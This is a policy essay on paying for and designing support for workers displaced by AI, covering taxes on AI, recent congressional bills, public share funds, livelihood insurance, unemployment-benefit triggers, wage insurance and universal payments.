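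Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a special AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to solve the government's debt problem. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, they complain that lawmakers began arguing over which tax to choose before deciding what it should achieve. They would rather reform capital taxes generally. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) propose taxing gains in wealth as they accrue or when heirs receive them, because owners can now leave shares to their children without ever paying tax on the increase.

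This broader approach is a more convincing way to pay for unemployment benefits. It would tax the money companies save by using AI, without requiring officials to decide which software counts as AI. But it would also tax profits unrelated to AI, and higher taxes on capital could discourage other investment.

### When the profits are abroad

Taxing AI profits is harder for a country that buys its AI from foreign companies. If a British law firm pays £10 million a year to an American AI company, the firm deducts the fee from its British profits, and the American company reports its profit elsewhere. Britain could collect £300,000 by charging 3 percent on the sale itself, wherever the seller is based. Digital services taxes work this way, as do withholding taxes on licence fees paid abroad.

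*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests these options in a simulated economy of households, firms, a government and the rest of the world. Robots earn an ordinary competitive profit, while the owners of AI models collect an extra profit worth about an eighth of output. When those owners are abroad, taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing power largely miss that extra profit, but a tax on sales or licence fees reaches it. Based on the model, Wossnig recommends taxing wealth and high incomes in a country that owns the AI companies, such as the United States. The results depend on strong assumptions. One is that the economy always produces as much as it can, so the model cannot show what happens to revenue in a recession, when unemployment funds need money most.

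Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, take a different view of where the profits will end up. In their framework, production needs both physical equipment and thinking, which people or AI can supply. If AI could do all the necessary thinking cheaply, equipment such as chips and robots would be the scarce input, and its owners would eventually receive nearly all income. Only taxing or publicly owning that equipment would then reduce inequality for long.

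Which side is right depends on how much AI companies compete. If one company's AI remains much better than the rest, that company can charge high licence fees, as Wossnig assumes. If many companies offer equally good models, prices will fall towards the cost of running them and more of the profit will go to the owners of the hardware. A tax on all income from capital would cover both cases, but only for profits that the country is able to tax.

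Few models estimate revenue and unemployment together. Dynan and colleagues come close with a scenario that combines rapid growth with 6 percent fewer workers. In it, federal debt falls by 49 percent of GDP after 30 years, but that figure leaves out new spending on displaced workers. Paying 6 percent of covered workers $469 a week all year would cost about $228 billion, or roughly 0.7 percent of GDP. If that share held for 30 years, the payments would offset a little over 20 of those 49 percentage points, before interest. The government could therefore afford permanent support in that scenario, but probably not if the jobs disappeared without the rapid growth.

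### Taxes on AI use in Congress

In August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar proposed a tax on tokens, the pieces of text or other data that language models process. The tax rate would rise with unemployment. According to PolicyRisk, an AI company would owe the larger of 2 percent of the tokens' market value or 3 percent of what customers pay for AI services while unemployment is at or below 5 percent. That unemployment rate includes people who have given up looking because they think no jobs are available. The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care, not for unemployment benefits.

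A tax on AI whose rate rises with unemployment would bring in more when people lose their jobs, provided that companies kept buying AI, whereas a payroll tax brings in less. But the rate would also rise in recessions that AI had not caused. It would rise little if AI mainly stopped firms from hiring and the graduates they would have hired took worse jobs instead of becoming unemployed.

Critics of token taxes doubt that tokens are a sensible thing to tax. Wossnig summarises Dave Friedman's objections to an earlier proposal for a fixed charge on each token. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge would soon be either too heavy or too small to matter. Casar's bill avoids most of these problems by taxing value instead of the number of tokens.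 Friedman's remaining objection is that taxing American providers favours foreign ones. A government can address this only by taxing sales to its own residents, whoever the seller is.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on September 24, 2026, would create an AI Horizon Fund. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes how new taxes on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms would pay for it. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. It would pay for training, service jobs and small-business programmes, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks.

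In Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praises the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals." But Kelly's office did not give Roll Call an estimate of how much its taxes would raise, and the bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

If current benefits replace half of the old wage, raising them to 75 percent would add about $20 billion a year to the cost of ordinary claims, even if AI displaced no one. That alone would use up the $30 billion in starting money in 18 months. The increase would probably be larger, because benefit caps leave many claimants with less than half their old wage.

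Leahey (2026) points out that the bill's tax on AI use applies to computer processing but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. A 1,500-word legal opinion would fit in one unit, while a 10-megabyte video clip would take about 1,000. The tax could therefore be much higher for a teenager making cartoons than for software that replaced a lawyer. The other two taxes avoid this problem, but their revenue depends on high advertising sales and profits. Advertisers might spend less if many of their customers lost their wages.

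### Charging the employers who adopt AI

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a separate scheme called AI Displacement Insurance. All workers, including freelancers, would have to join, and companies that used more AI would pay larger contributions. These charges resemble experience rating, except that they depend on how much AI a firm uses instead of on its layoffs.

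According to the proposal itself, the charges could discourage companies, particularly small ones, from using AI. They could also fall on the wrong firms. A clinic that used AI to see more patients and hired extra nurses would pay more than a call centre that used less AI but dismissed half its staff. Charging for layoffs would target the call centre better, but it would miss firms that reduced their staff by not replacing people who left.

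Former claimants who earned more than $400,000 within five years would also be asked to return part of their income, but this would raise very little. If one claimant in 200 later earned $500,000 in a year and paid back 5 percent of it, the scheme would receive $125 per claimant, compared with a typical benefit of about $12,200.

### Public funds that own shares

A government that owns shares receives part of the profits without having to define AI or adjust a tax rate. It can use the dividends, or sell a small part of its shares each year, to support people whose wages have fallen. A fund that pays out 5 percent a year would need $1.9 trillion to provide $95 billion a year and about $7.6 trillion to provide $379 billion.

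The government has to buy the shares before investors recognise how profitable AI will be. If it waits until mass displacement is obvious, share prices will already include the expected profits, and the fund will earn only an ordinary return. But if it buys early with borrowed money and AI proves less profitable than expected, taxpayers will have to cover the loss.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would avoid the purchase by taking half the equity of large AI companies as a one-time tax. Roll Call reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* sets the yearly payout at 5 percent of the fund's value, for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing.

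Taking the shares would cost the existing owners, who may include workers' pension funds, half their stake. Investors might also refuse to finance a new AI company if they expected the government to take half of it once it succeeded, or companies might move abroad before reaching the threshold. A smaller tax in shares would weaken both incentives but also produce a smaller fund. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) also objects that the bill would give the government wide regulatory power over the industry.

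Share funds can also lose value when people most need the payouts. If a crash cut the value of a $1.9 trillion fund by 40 percent, a 5 percent payout would fall from $95 billion to $57 billion. A fund that held shares across the whole economy, not only in AI companies, would be less exposed to one industry's collapse and would also include firms that save money by using AI. But it could still lose value in a slump like the one in 2008.

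### Contracts that pay when livelihoods disappear

The economist Robert Shiller proposed letting people insure their livelihoods against large economic changes. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* develops a version that pays according to the average income of an occupation. Suppose restaurant workers earn $25,000 on average when they buy a contract that covers any fall in that average below $22,500, a drop of 10 percent. If the average then falls to $20,000, the contract pays each of them $2,500. A worker receives the same payment whether she keeps her job, loses it or finds a better one.

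This design avoids two problems that make private unemployment insurance difficult. The payment gives a worker no reason to stay unemployed, because it does not depend on her own income. And she is unlikely to know more than the seller about the future of her whole occupation. But she may lose her job in a good year for restaurants and receive nothing.

The article suggests several reasons why nobody sells these contracts. Few people understand them, most buyers would pay for years without receiving anything, and the first company to explain them would soon lose customers to imitators. Workers may also expect the government to rescue them. To help a market develop, the government could publish reliable income figures from tax returns, run an exchange for the contracts and subsidise early buyers. If it made everyone buy them, however, people could choose contracts that return their money in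 ordinary times and give little help in a disaster.

AI might first eliminate the jobs of the least experienced workers, which would create a further problem. If half of all paralegals lost their jobs and the better-paid half stayed, the average income of paralegals would rise and the contract would pay nothing. An index would have to follow the people who were paralegals when they bought the contract, including those who no longer had work.

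The seller must also be able to pay. A bank that had sold contracts to clerks, translators and programmers could owe them all money in the same year, the kind of correlated loss that ruins insurers. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes preventing default by setting the money aside at the start.

Hanson's plan starts with a broad mix of shares, bonds and property. A trustee splits each $100 of these assets into two certificates. The holder of the first receives the assets if a defined collapse in employment happens by a certain date, and the holder of the second receives them if it doesn't. The assets are set aside from the start, so nobody has to raise money for the payout later. Together the two certificates are always worth $100, so if the first sells for $2, the second sells for $98. At that price, a worker can spend $2,000 on certificates that pay out $100,000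 of assets if the collapse happens. An investor who buys the second certificate for $98 gets $100 of assets if the collapse doesn't happen, and loses everything if it does.

The price would also give some information about the risk. Hanson treats the price ratio as a probability, but this could be misleading. If investors expected the assets to double in value after the collapse, a price of $2 would imply a probability of about 1 percent, not 2 percent.

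Hanson's example of a collapse is a fall in labour force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years. In the United States more than 60 percent of adults are in the labour force, so the loss of one job in ten would not come close to triggering a payment. Contracts with several thresholds could cover smaller losses but would cost more because those losses are more likely.

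Hanson estimates that insuring one year's wages from a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. Insuring ten years' wages would cost about $3,000 a year, which few people earning $30,000 could afford. Hanson suggests that technology companies or local governments could buy certificates for workers, but notes that current regulations may prevent their sale. Covering all 155.5 million workers for $100,000 each would require trustees to split about $15.6 trillion of assets in advance. The certificates would be worth less if mass unemployment led to violence or to the government seizing the assets. Hanson argues that this becomes less likely as more people hold certificates.

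## Who should be paid, when and for how long

Hanson's certificates would pay their holders after employment collapsed, including those who still had jobs. Legislators designing a public scheme must decide whether the cause of a job loss matters, what should trigger extra help and how long it should last. They must also choose between cash, training and a top-up for workers whose pay has fallen.

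### Proving what caused a layoff

A scheme only for people displaced by AI would be smaller than one for everyone out of work. The United States has tried a similar scheme for trade. From 1962, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered longer benefits and free training to workers who could prove they had lost their jobs to imports. President Kennedy had promised it as part of his push for lower tariffs.

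Officials received 26 applications for US trade adjustment assistance in the programme's first six years and approved none, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. The fall probably had more to do with how officials read the rules than with why people were losing their jobs. The programme lapsed in 2022, when Congress failed to renew it.

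Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, never reached most of the people it was meant to help. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Those who qualified often waited months or years for help.

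Researchers disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the people it reached. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared recipients with other unemployed workers over four years. Recipients nearly caught up in employment and earnings by the end, but they had lost so much income while training that Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. Mathematica warned that four years might be too short and that the recession could have distorted the results.

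Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. Some investigators who judged applications were much more lenient than others, so similar workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Using this near-random variation, Hyman found that retrained workers gave up about $10,000 in income during training and then earned $50,000 more over ten years. This method is more convincing because people who seek help may have worse prospects to begin with. But it measures the effect only on borderline cases, and the gains faded in states where training was short.

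Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder than proving that imports did, because customs officers record imports but nobody records the tasks that software takes over. Suppose AI causes one million of the roughly 19 million layoffs in a year, and officials judge 90 percent of cases correctly. They would turn away 100,000 people displaced by AI and accept 1.8 million who lost their jobs for other reasons, who would make up two-thirds of recipients.

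Equitable Growth suggests presuming that workers in certain high-risk occupations qualify. That would be quicker, but it would miss a cleaner who lost her job because AI replaced the people whose office she cleaned. No test of why someone was laid off can help a graduate whom nobody hired.

### One scheme for everyone out of work

Martha Gimbel, writing in The Argument, opposes what she calls "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders". Nobody knows which workers AI will displace, so a scheme for a chosen group could easily help the wrong one. Unemployment insurance already operates in every state and covers people in every industry. In a brief for NELP, the workers' rights group, Evermore draws a similar lesson from the pandemic, when Congress added temporary programmes to a weak permanent one.

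The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that Congress might not renew a separate AI programme. It also recommends higher and longer benefits for all unemployed workers. A general scheme avoids adding an eligibility test when many eligible people already fail to claim. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this to confusing rules and complicated applications.

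Extending benefits for everyone, whatever the cause of their job loss, costs more. At the benefit levels and claim lengths the Department of Labor expects for fiscal 2026, state unemployment funds pay about 5.7 million people a year, and about a third of them use up their benefits. Giving that third another 26 weeks would cost up to $23 billion a year, even if AI displaced nobody.

There is also a case for basing help on the cause of a job loss, since a bookkeeper whose whole occupation is shrinking may need more help than one whose employer lost a contract. Targeted help may also make change more acceptable to voters. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, studied the 2004 American election and found that the governing party lost more votes over job losses caused by foreign competition than over other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had refused more applications for trade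 assistance.

Equitable Growth would combine the two approaches, with a much higher floor for everyone and a supplement for people who face unusual harm. It says it would be odd to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI more generously than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. Solon and Gramm, in a commentary carried by the Hudson Institute, reject both approaches. They argue that earlier transition aid did little for its recipients and raised costs for everyone else, and that more of it could leave millions idle. The trade programme's history supports part of this, but Hyman's results suggest that reaching too few people was a bigger failure than the help it gave.

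### What should switch on extra help

Extended Benefits already depend on triggers, but Congress has repeatedly overridden those triggers with temporary laws during recessions. The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats proposed in October 2026, would automatically double the duration of benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.

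A trigger of this kind needs no vote in Congress and no proof of what caused the job losses, and it works well for a sudden shock. The national unemployment rate has reached 8.5 percent in four slumps since the Second World War: in the mid-1970s, in the early 1980s, after 2008 and in 2020.

It could miss a slow one entirely. The extra unemployment at any moment depends on how many people lose their jobs each year and how long each stays out of work:

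Extra unemployment rate ≈ share of workers displaced each year × average years out of work

Suppose AI displaces 10 percent of workers, each of whom needs a year to find another job, and unemployment starts at 4 percent.

| Period over which employers displace 10 percent of workers | Highest unemployment rate | Would 52 weeks of benefits be available? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 percent | Yes |
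| 2 years | 9 percent | Yes |
| 5 years | 6 percent | No |
| 10 years | 5 percent | No |

In every row, the same number of people lose a year's work. In the last two rows, they would get only 26 weeks of benefits, plus any smaller extension that a lower threshold allowed.

People who leave the labour force also lower the measured unemployment rate, as happened when workers moved onto disability benefits. If another eight million Americans lost their jobs and kept looking for work, the rate would be about 8.7 percent. If two million of them stopped looking, it would be 7.6 percent, and everyone still searching would lose the longer benefits.

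The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work would be a better measure, because it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they keep looking for work. In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate shares. An index could also count people stuck in part-time work or in jobs that pay far less than their old ones. But legislators would have to agree on how much weight to give each factor, and a complicated index is easier to dispute than an unemployment rate.

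Wyden's bill partly avoids the problem by tying some help to the person instead of the economy. Its Transition Wages would give workers displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, but this again requires proof that technology caused the job loss. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) also describes a jobseeker's allowance for people whom regular insurance leaves out, such as gig workers.

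Blake cites a Roll Call report that people who retrain could receive income support under the bill for up to two years. That would fit if the 52 weeks were added to the regular 26 and followed by 26 weeks of Transition Wages, but CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) treats 52 weeks as the total. The bill was unlikely to pass a Senate without a Democratic majority. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

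### Longer benefits when jobs are scarce

People may search less hard for work while benefits last. This moral hazard is the usual objection to long benefits, but it may matter less in a slump. Suppose a city has 500 qualified job seekers and 100 vacancies. If 50 people stop applying, employers still fill all 100 jobs. In a boom with 80 job seekers and 100 vacancies, each person who stops applying leaves another job empty.

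Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez turned this idea into a rule in 2018. They began with the standard replacement rate, the one at which the value of a little more insurance equals the cost of the job search it discourages. Then they added a correction:

Best replacement rate = standard rate + correction for vacancies per job seeker

The correction is positive if there are too few vacancies per job seeker and if higher benefits raise that ratio. Landais and colleagues conclude from American evidence that both conditions hold in slumps, so benefits should be more generous in slumps and less generous in booms.

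Some Austrian evidence supports the crowding argument. In the late 1980s Austria gave older workers in certain regions up to four years of benefits. Rafael Lalive, Landais and Josef Zweimüller found in 2015 that job seekers in those regions who did not qualify found work faster.

Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender (2012) used 20 years of German records to study how individuals respond to longer unemployment benefits. Workers qualified for longer benefits on reaching certain birthdays, so the researchers compared people just above and below those ages. Each extra month of available benefits lengthened the average time out of work by about a tenth of a month, or three days. The effect was about the same or slightly smaller in recessions. But many more people used up their benefits in recessions, so more of the money from an extension went to people who would have been out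 of work anyway.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Missouri, which cut the maximum length of benefits by 16 weeks in 2011, when unemployment was still high. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas (2018) found that the cut shortened time out of work by about four weeks, or about a quarter of a week for each week of benefits removed. Contrary to the crowding argument, the people who went back to work sooner did not seem to take jobs from others.

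Longer benefits might also lead employers to create fewer jobs, because workers can hold out for higher wages. Marcus Hagedorn, Iourii Manovskii and Kurt Mitman estimated that ending the federal extension at the close of 2013 created about 1.8 million jobs the next year. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) found a much smaller effect. They studied states that received longer or shorter benefits because their first unemployment figures were wrong, and estimated that the extensions after 2008 raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Their comparison is more persuasive because a statistical error should be unrelated to how many jobs local employers want to fill.

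The German and Missouri estimates imply that another 26 weeks of benefits would keep the average claimant out of work for roughly three to six weeks longer. That delay matters, but most of the money would still go to weeks when people would have been unemployed anyway.

When AI causes the job losses, how long benefits should last depends largely on whether vacancies are scarce in every occupation. If the job seekers are bookkeepers and the only vacancies are in nursing, fewer applications for bookkeeping jobs do little harm. But a long benefit could also delay a bookkeeper's decision to train as a nurse, which would be harmful if bookkeeping was never going to recover.

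### How benefit caps treat a high earner

Florida pays at most $275 a week in unemployment benefits for 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Senator Wyden's bill would require states to replace 75 percent of wages for at least 26 weeks. States could cap the weekly benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

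Suppose a receptionist earns $700 a week and an analyst earns $2,500, or $130,000 a year, in a state where the average is $1,500.

| | Receptionist | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly benefit under Florida's cap | $275 (39 percent of old wage) | $275 (11 percent) |
| Most she can receive in total | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Weekly benefit under the bill, at the lowest cap it allows | $525 (75 percent) | $1,000 (40 percent) |
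| Total over 26 weeks | $13,650 | $26,000 |

Florida's maximum would replace less than a week and a half of the analyst's pay. But if a state that taxes only the first $7,000 of pay raised its cap, taxes on jobs like the receptionist's would help pay for the analyst's larger benefit, which may be unfair. A state that raises the cap therefore has good reason to raise the taxable wage as well.

### Cash, training, shorter hours or a wage top-up

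Unemployment benefits go to people without work, while wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a job that pays less than their old one. If an analyst who earned $80,000 accepts a job at $60,000, a scheme that covers half the loss pays her $10,000 a year for a limited time. She gets nothing until she starts work, so the payment rewards her for taking a job.

Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for workers over 50. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above and below that age. Eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years, after which the effect faded. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total. The insurance returned more to the government than it cost, because people went back to work and paid tax sooner.

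A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within six months, but this raised the share who found one in time by only about four percentage points. The American result may also depend on the small number of workers involved. If thousands of displaced analysts in one city were all willing to take jobs paying $60,000, they would compete with one another and with people already looking for those jobs.

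In a French experiment, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young graduates who received job-search help across 235 local labour markets. Those who got help found stable jobs sooner, but some of this gain came from displacing graduates who did not get help, especially where jobs were scarce.

Third Way, a centrist think tank, calls skills "the most powerful defense against technological disruption". In randomised trials, American programmes that screened applicants and trained them for particular industries with vacancies raised earnings by more than a tenth. Those programmes served carefully selected low-wage workers, so they may not work as well for a 55-year-old accountant. Training also takes time, and AI may be able to do the new job before the student has finished.

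Short-time work, which the European Union's SURE loans supported, keeps people in their jobs on shorter hours while the government replaces part of their lost pay. Giupponi and Landais (2023) studied Italy's scheme after 2008, using differences in firms' eligibility. The scheme greatly reduced hours per worker and saved many jobs. But weak firms were especially likely to use it, and when the slump persisted, it kept workers in those firms who could have moved to stronger ones.

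Unconditional cash leaves the choice to the recipient. Fortune (2026) reports that people in basic income pilots, usually low-income, spent more on basic needs and kept working. The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. That reduction is modest, but people who know the money will stop after three years have a reason to keep their jobs.

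| Form of help | Temporary shock | Lasting shock |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Good, if they last as long as the slump | Run out while people still need them |
| Wage insurance | Useful, but may move people out of jobs that would return | Good if lower-paid jobs exist; useless to people who find none |
| Retraining | Often too slow | Good if people can identify work that AI will not soon do |
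| Short-time work | Good | Poor, because it delays moves out of shrinking firms |
| Unconditional cash | Poorly targeted | Reaches people with no recent job, but costs far more |

### Four ways to put the pieces together

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes two tiers of support because nobody knows which kind of shock AI will cause. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small sum, financed by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce across the economy, the government could increase the dividend.

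The advantage is that both tiers would exist before anyone knew which was needed. People may also agree more easily to share the gains before they know whether they will be among the winners. But the first tier requires proof that AI caused a layoff, which raises the same difficulties as the trade programme. Congress could avoid this by opening the first tier to every displaced worker.

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has favoured wage insurance for decades. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed covering half of a displaced worker's lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years after the layoff. He now offers a costed plan for workers affected by AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

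Suppose AI displaces 5 percent of covered workers, or 7.8 million people, who earned the average wage of $78,000 and quickly find jobs that pay 20 percent less. Under the 2001 terms, wage insurance would pay each of them $7,800 a year, for a total of roughly $61 billion a year, or $122 billion over two years. That is more than the $95 billion cost of giving each of them 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, though the tax they paid in their new jobs would offset part of the cost of wage insurance. If few of them found work, wage insurance would cost much less, because only those with new jobs would receive it.

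Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, focuses more on who runs the scheme. Unions and similar worker organisations would operate funds alongside the state ones, and workers could choose between them. The funds would pay benefits, arrange training and match people with jobs. Employers and workers would contribute to them, and the federal government would subsidise them. Many of Denmark's voluntary unemployment funds already have links to unions.

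Hertel-Fernandez also wants the scheme to rebuild unions, whose members have fallen from about a third of American workers in the 1950s to a tenth. A union that knows an industry may give better advice than a state office. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

However, a smaller fund made up mostly of translators or call-centre workers would have highly correlated losses, and one new AI model could empty it. The proposal would have states transfer enough money to cover the benefits, which keeps the risk in the larger pool. But a fund that can pass on all its costs has less reason to check claims carefully. People who dislike unions may also object to public money helping unions recruit.

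The philosopher Tom Parr asks what insurance people would choose under fair conditions, an idea that comes from Ronald Dworkin. In this thought experiment, everyone has the same amount to spend on insurance and knows the average risk of losing a job to automation, but nobody knows their own risk. On this view, a just government should provide at least the cover that most people would buy.

Parr expects people to insure their incomes first. But most also value work for the skills, company and standing it brings, so they would pay for retraining and for policies that create jobs. They would mostly reject a tax that slowed automation, because they would lose the benefits of cheaper production. The argument is based on what people themselves want, so the government does not have to decide that work is part of a good life.

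It does require guessing what people would choose, and their choices depend on facts still in dispute. If one worker in 20 will lose their job and retraining costs $10,000, cover for it costs $500 per worker. That is well worth buying if retraining raises later earnings by $50,000, as Hyman found, but not if Mathematica was right. People might also buy less job training if they thought AI would leave few jobs to train for.

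### When insurance gives way to a universal payment

Insurance tied to past work makes sense when most people earn a wage, only some lose it, and those who do can usually earn one again. AI could undermine these conditions one at a time. Wage insurance would still help displaced workers who found only worse jobs, but for those who found none, a benefit with no time limit would become something like an early pension.

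The hardest case is a generation that never gets a first job and so never qualifies for benefits. A reader of The Argument's article says that if AI did all the work, removing the time limit on benefits would permanently divide people who had a job when AI arrived from people who were still at college. Removing the requirement to have worked as well would turn the benefits into a basic income.

A universal payment solves the problem of deciding who is eligible, but it is very expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. If a tenth of covered workers were displaced, paying them the average unemployment benefit all year would cost less than an eighth as much and give each of them about twice as much. Higher taxes on people with good incomes could recover much of the cost of a universal payment, but the government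 would first have to persuade them to accept those taxes.

A jobseeker's allowance, like the tax-funded assistance that Britain created in 1934, lies between the two. It could support a graduate without a work record and exclude people who already have enough income. Its weakness is that claimants must look for work, which would be pointless if there were hardly any vacancies.

Some critics object to universal payments for reasons other than cost. An essay in Democracy Journal argues for "Universal Economic Dignity, Not Universal Basic Income". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls financial support necessary but insufficient, and says society should keep looking for ways to maintain full employment. Anthropic sells the technology that may displace people, so it has an interest in how the public sees the problem. Still, its view is consistent with Parr's claim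 that people would insure more than their incomes.

Starting with small payments avoids some of the difficulty. The economist Betsey Stevenson also favours a digital dividend, which the Ford School at the University of Michigan compares with Alaska's yearly payments from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend did not reduce total employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on, so its effects are weak evidence of how people would respond to a full income.

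A government could also write the increase into law. Suppose the dividend rose by $50 a month for every percentage point by which the share of adults in work fell. After a ten-point fall, everyone would receive $500 a month, at a cost of $1.6 trillion a year. A laid-off analyst with a $3,000 mortgage payment would still need insurance, and a graduate who had never found a job would have to manage on the $500.
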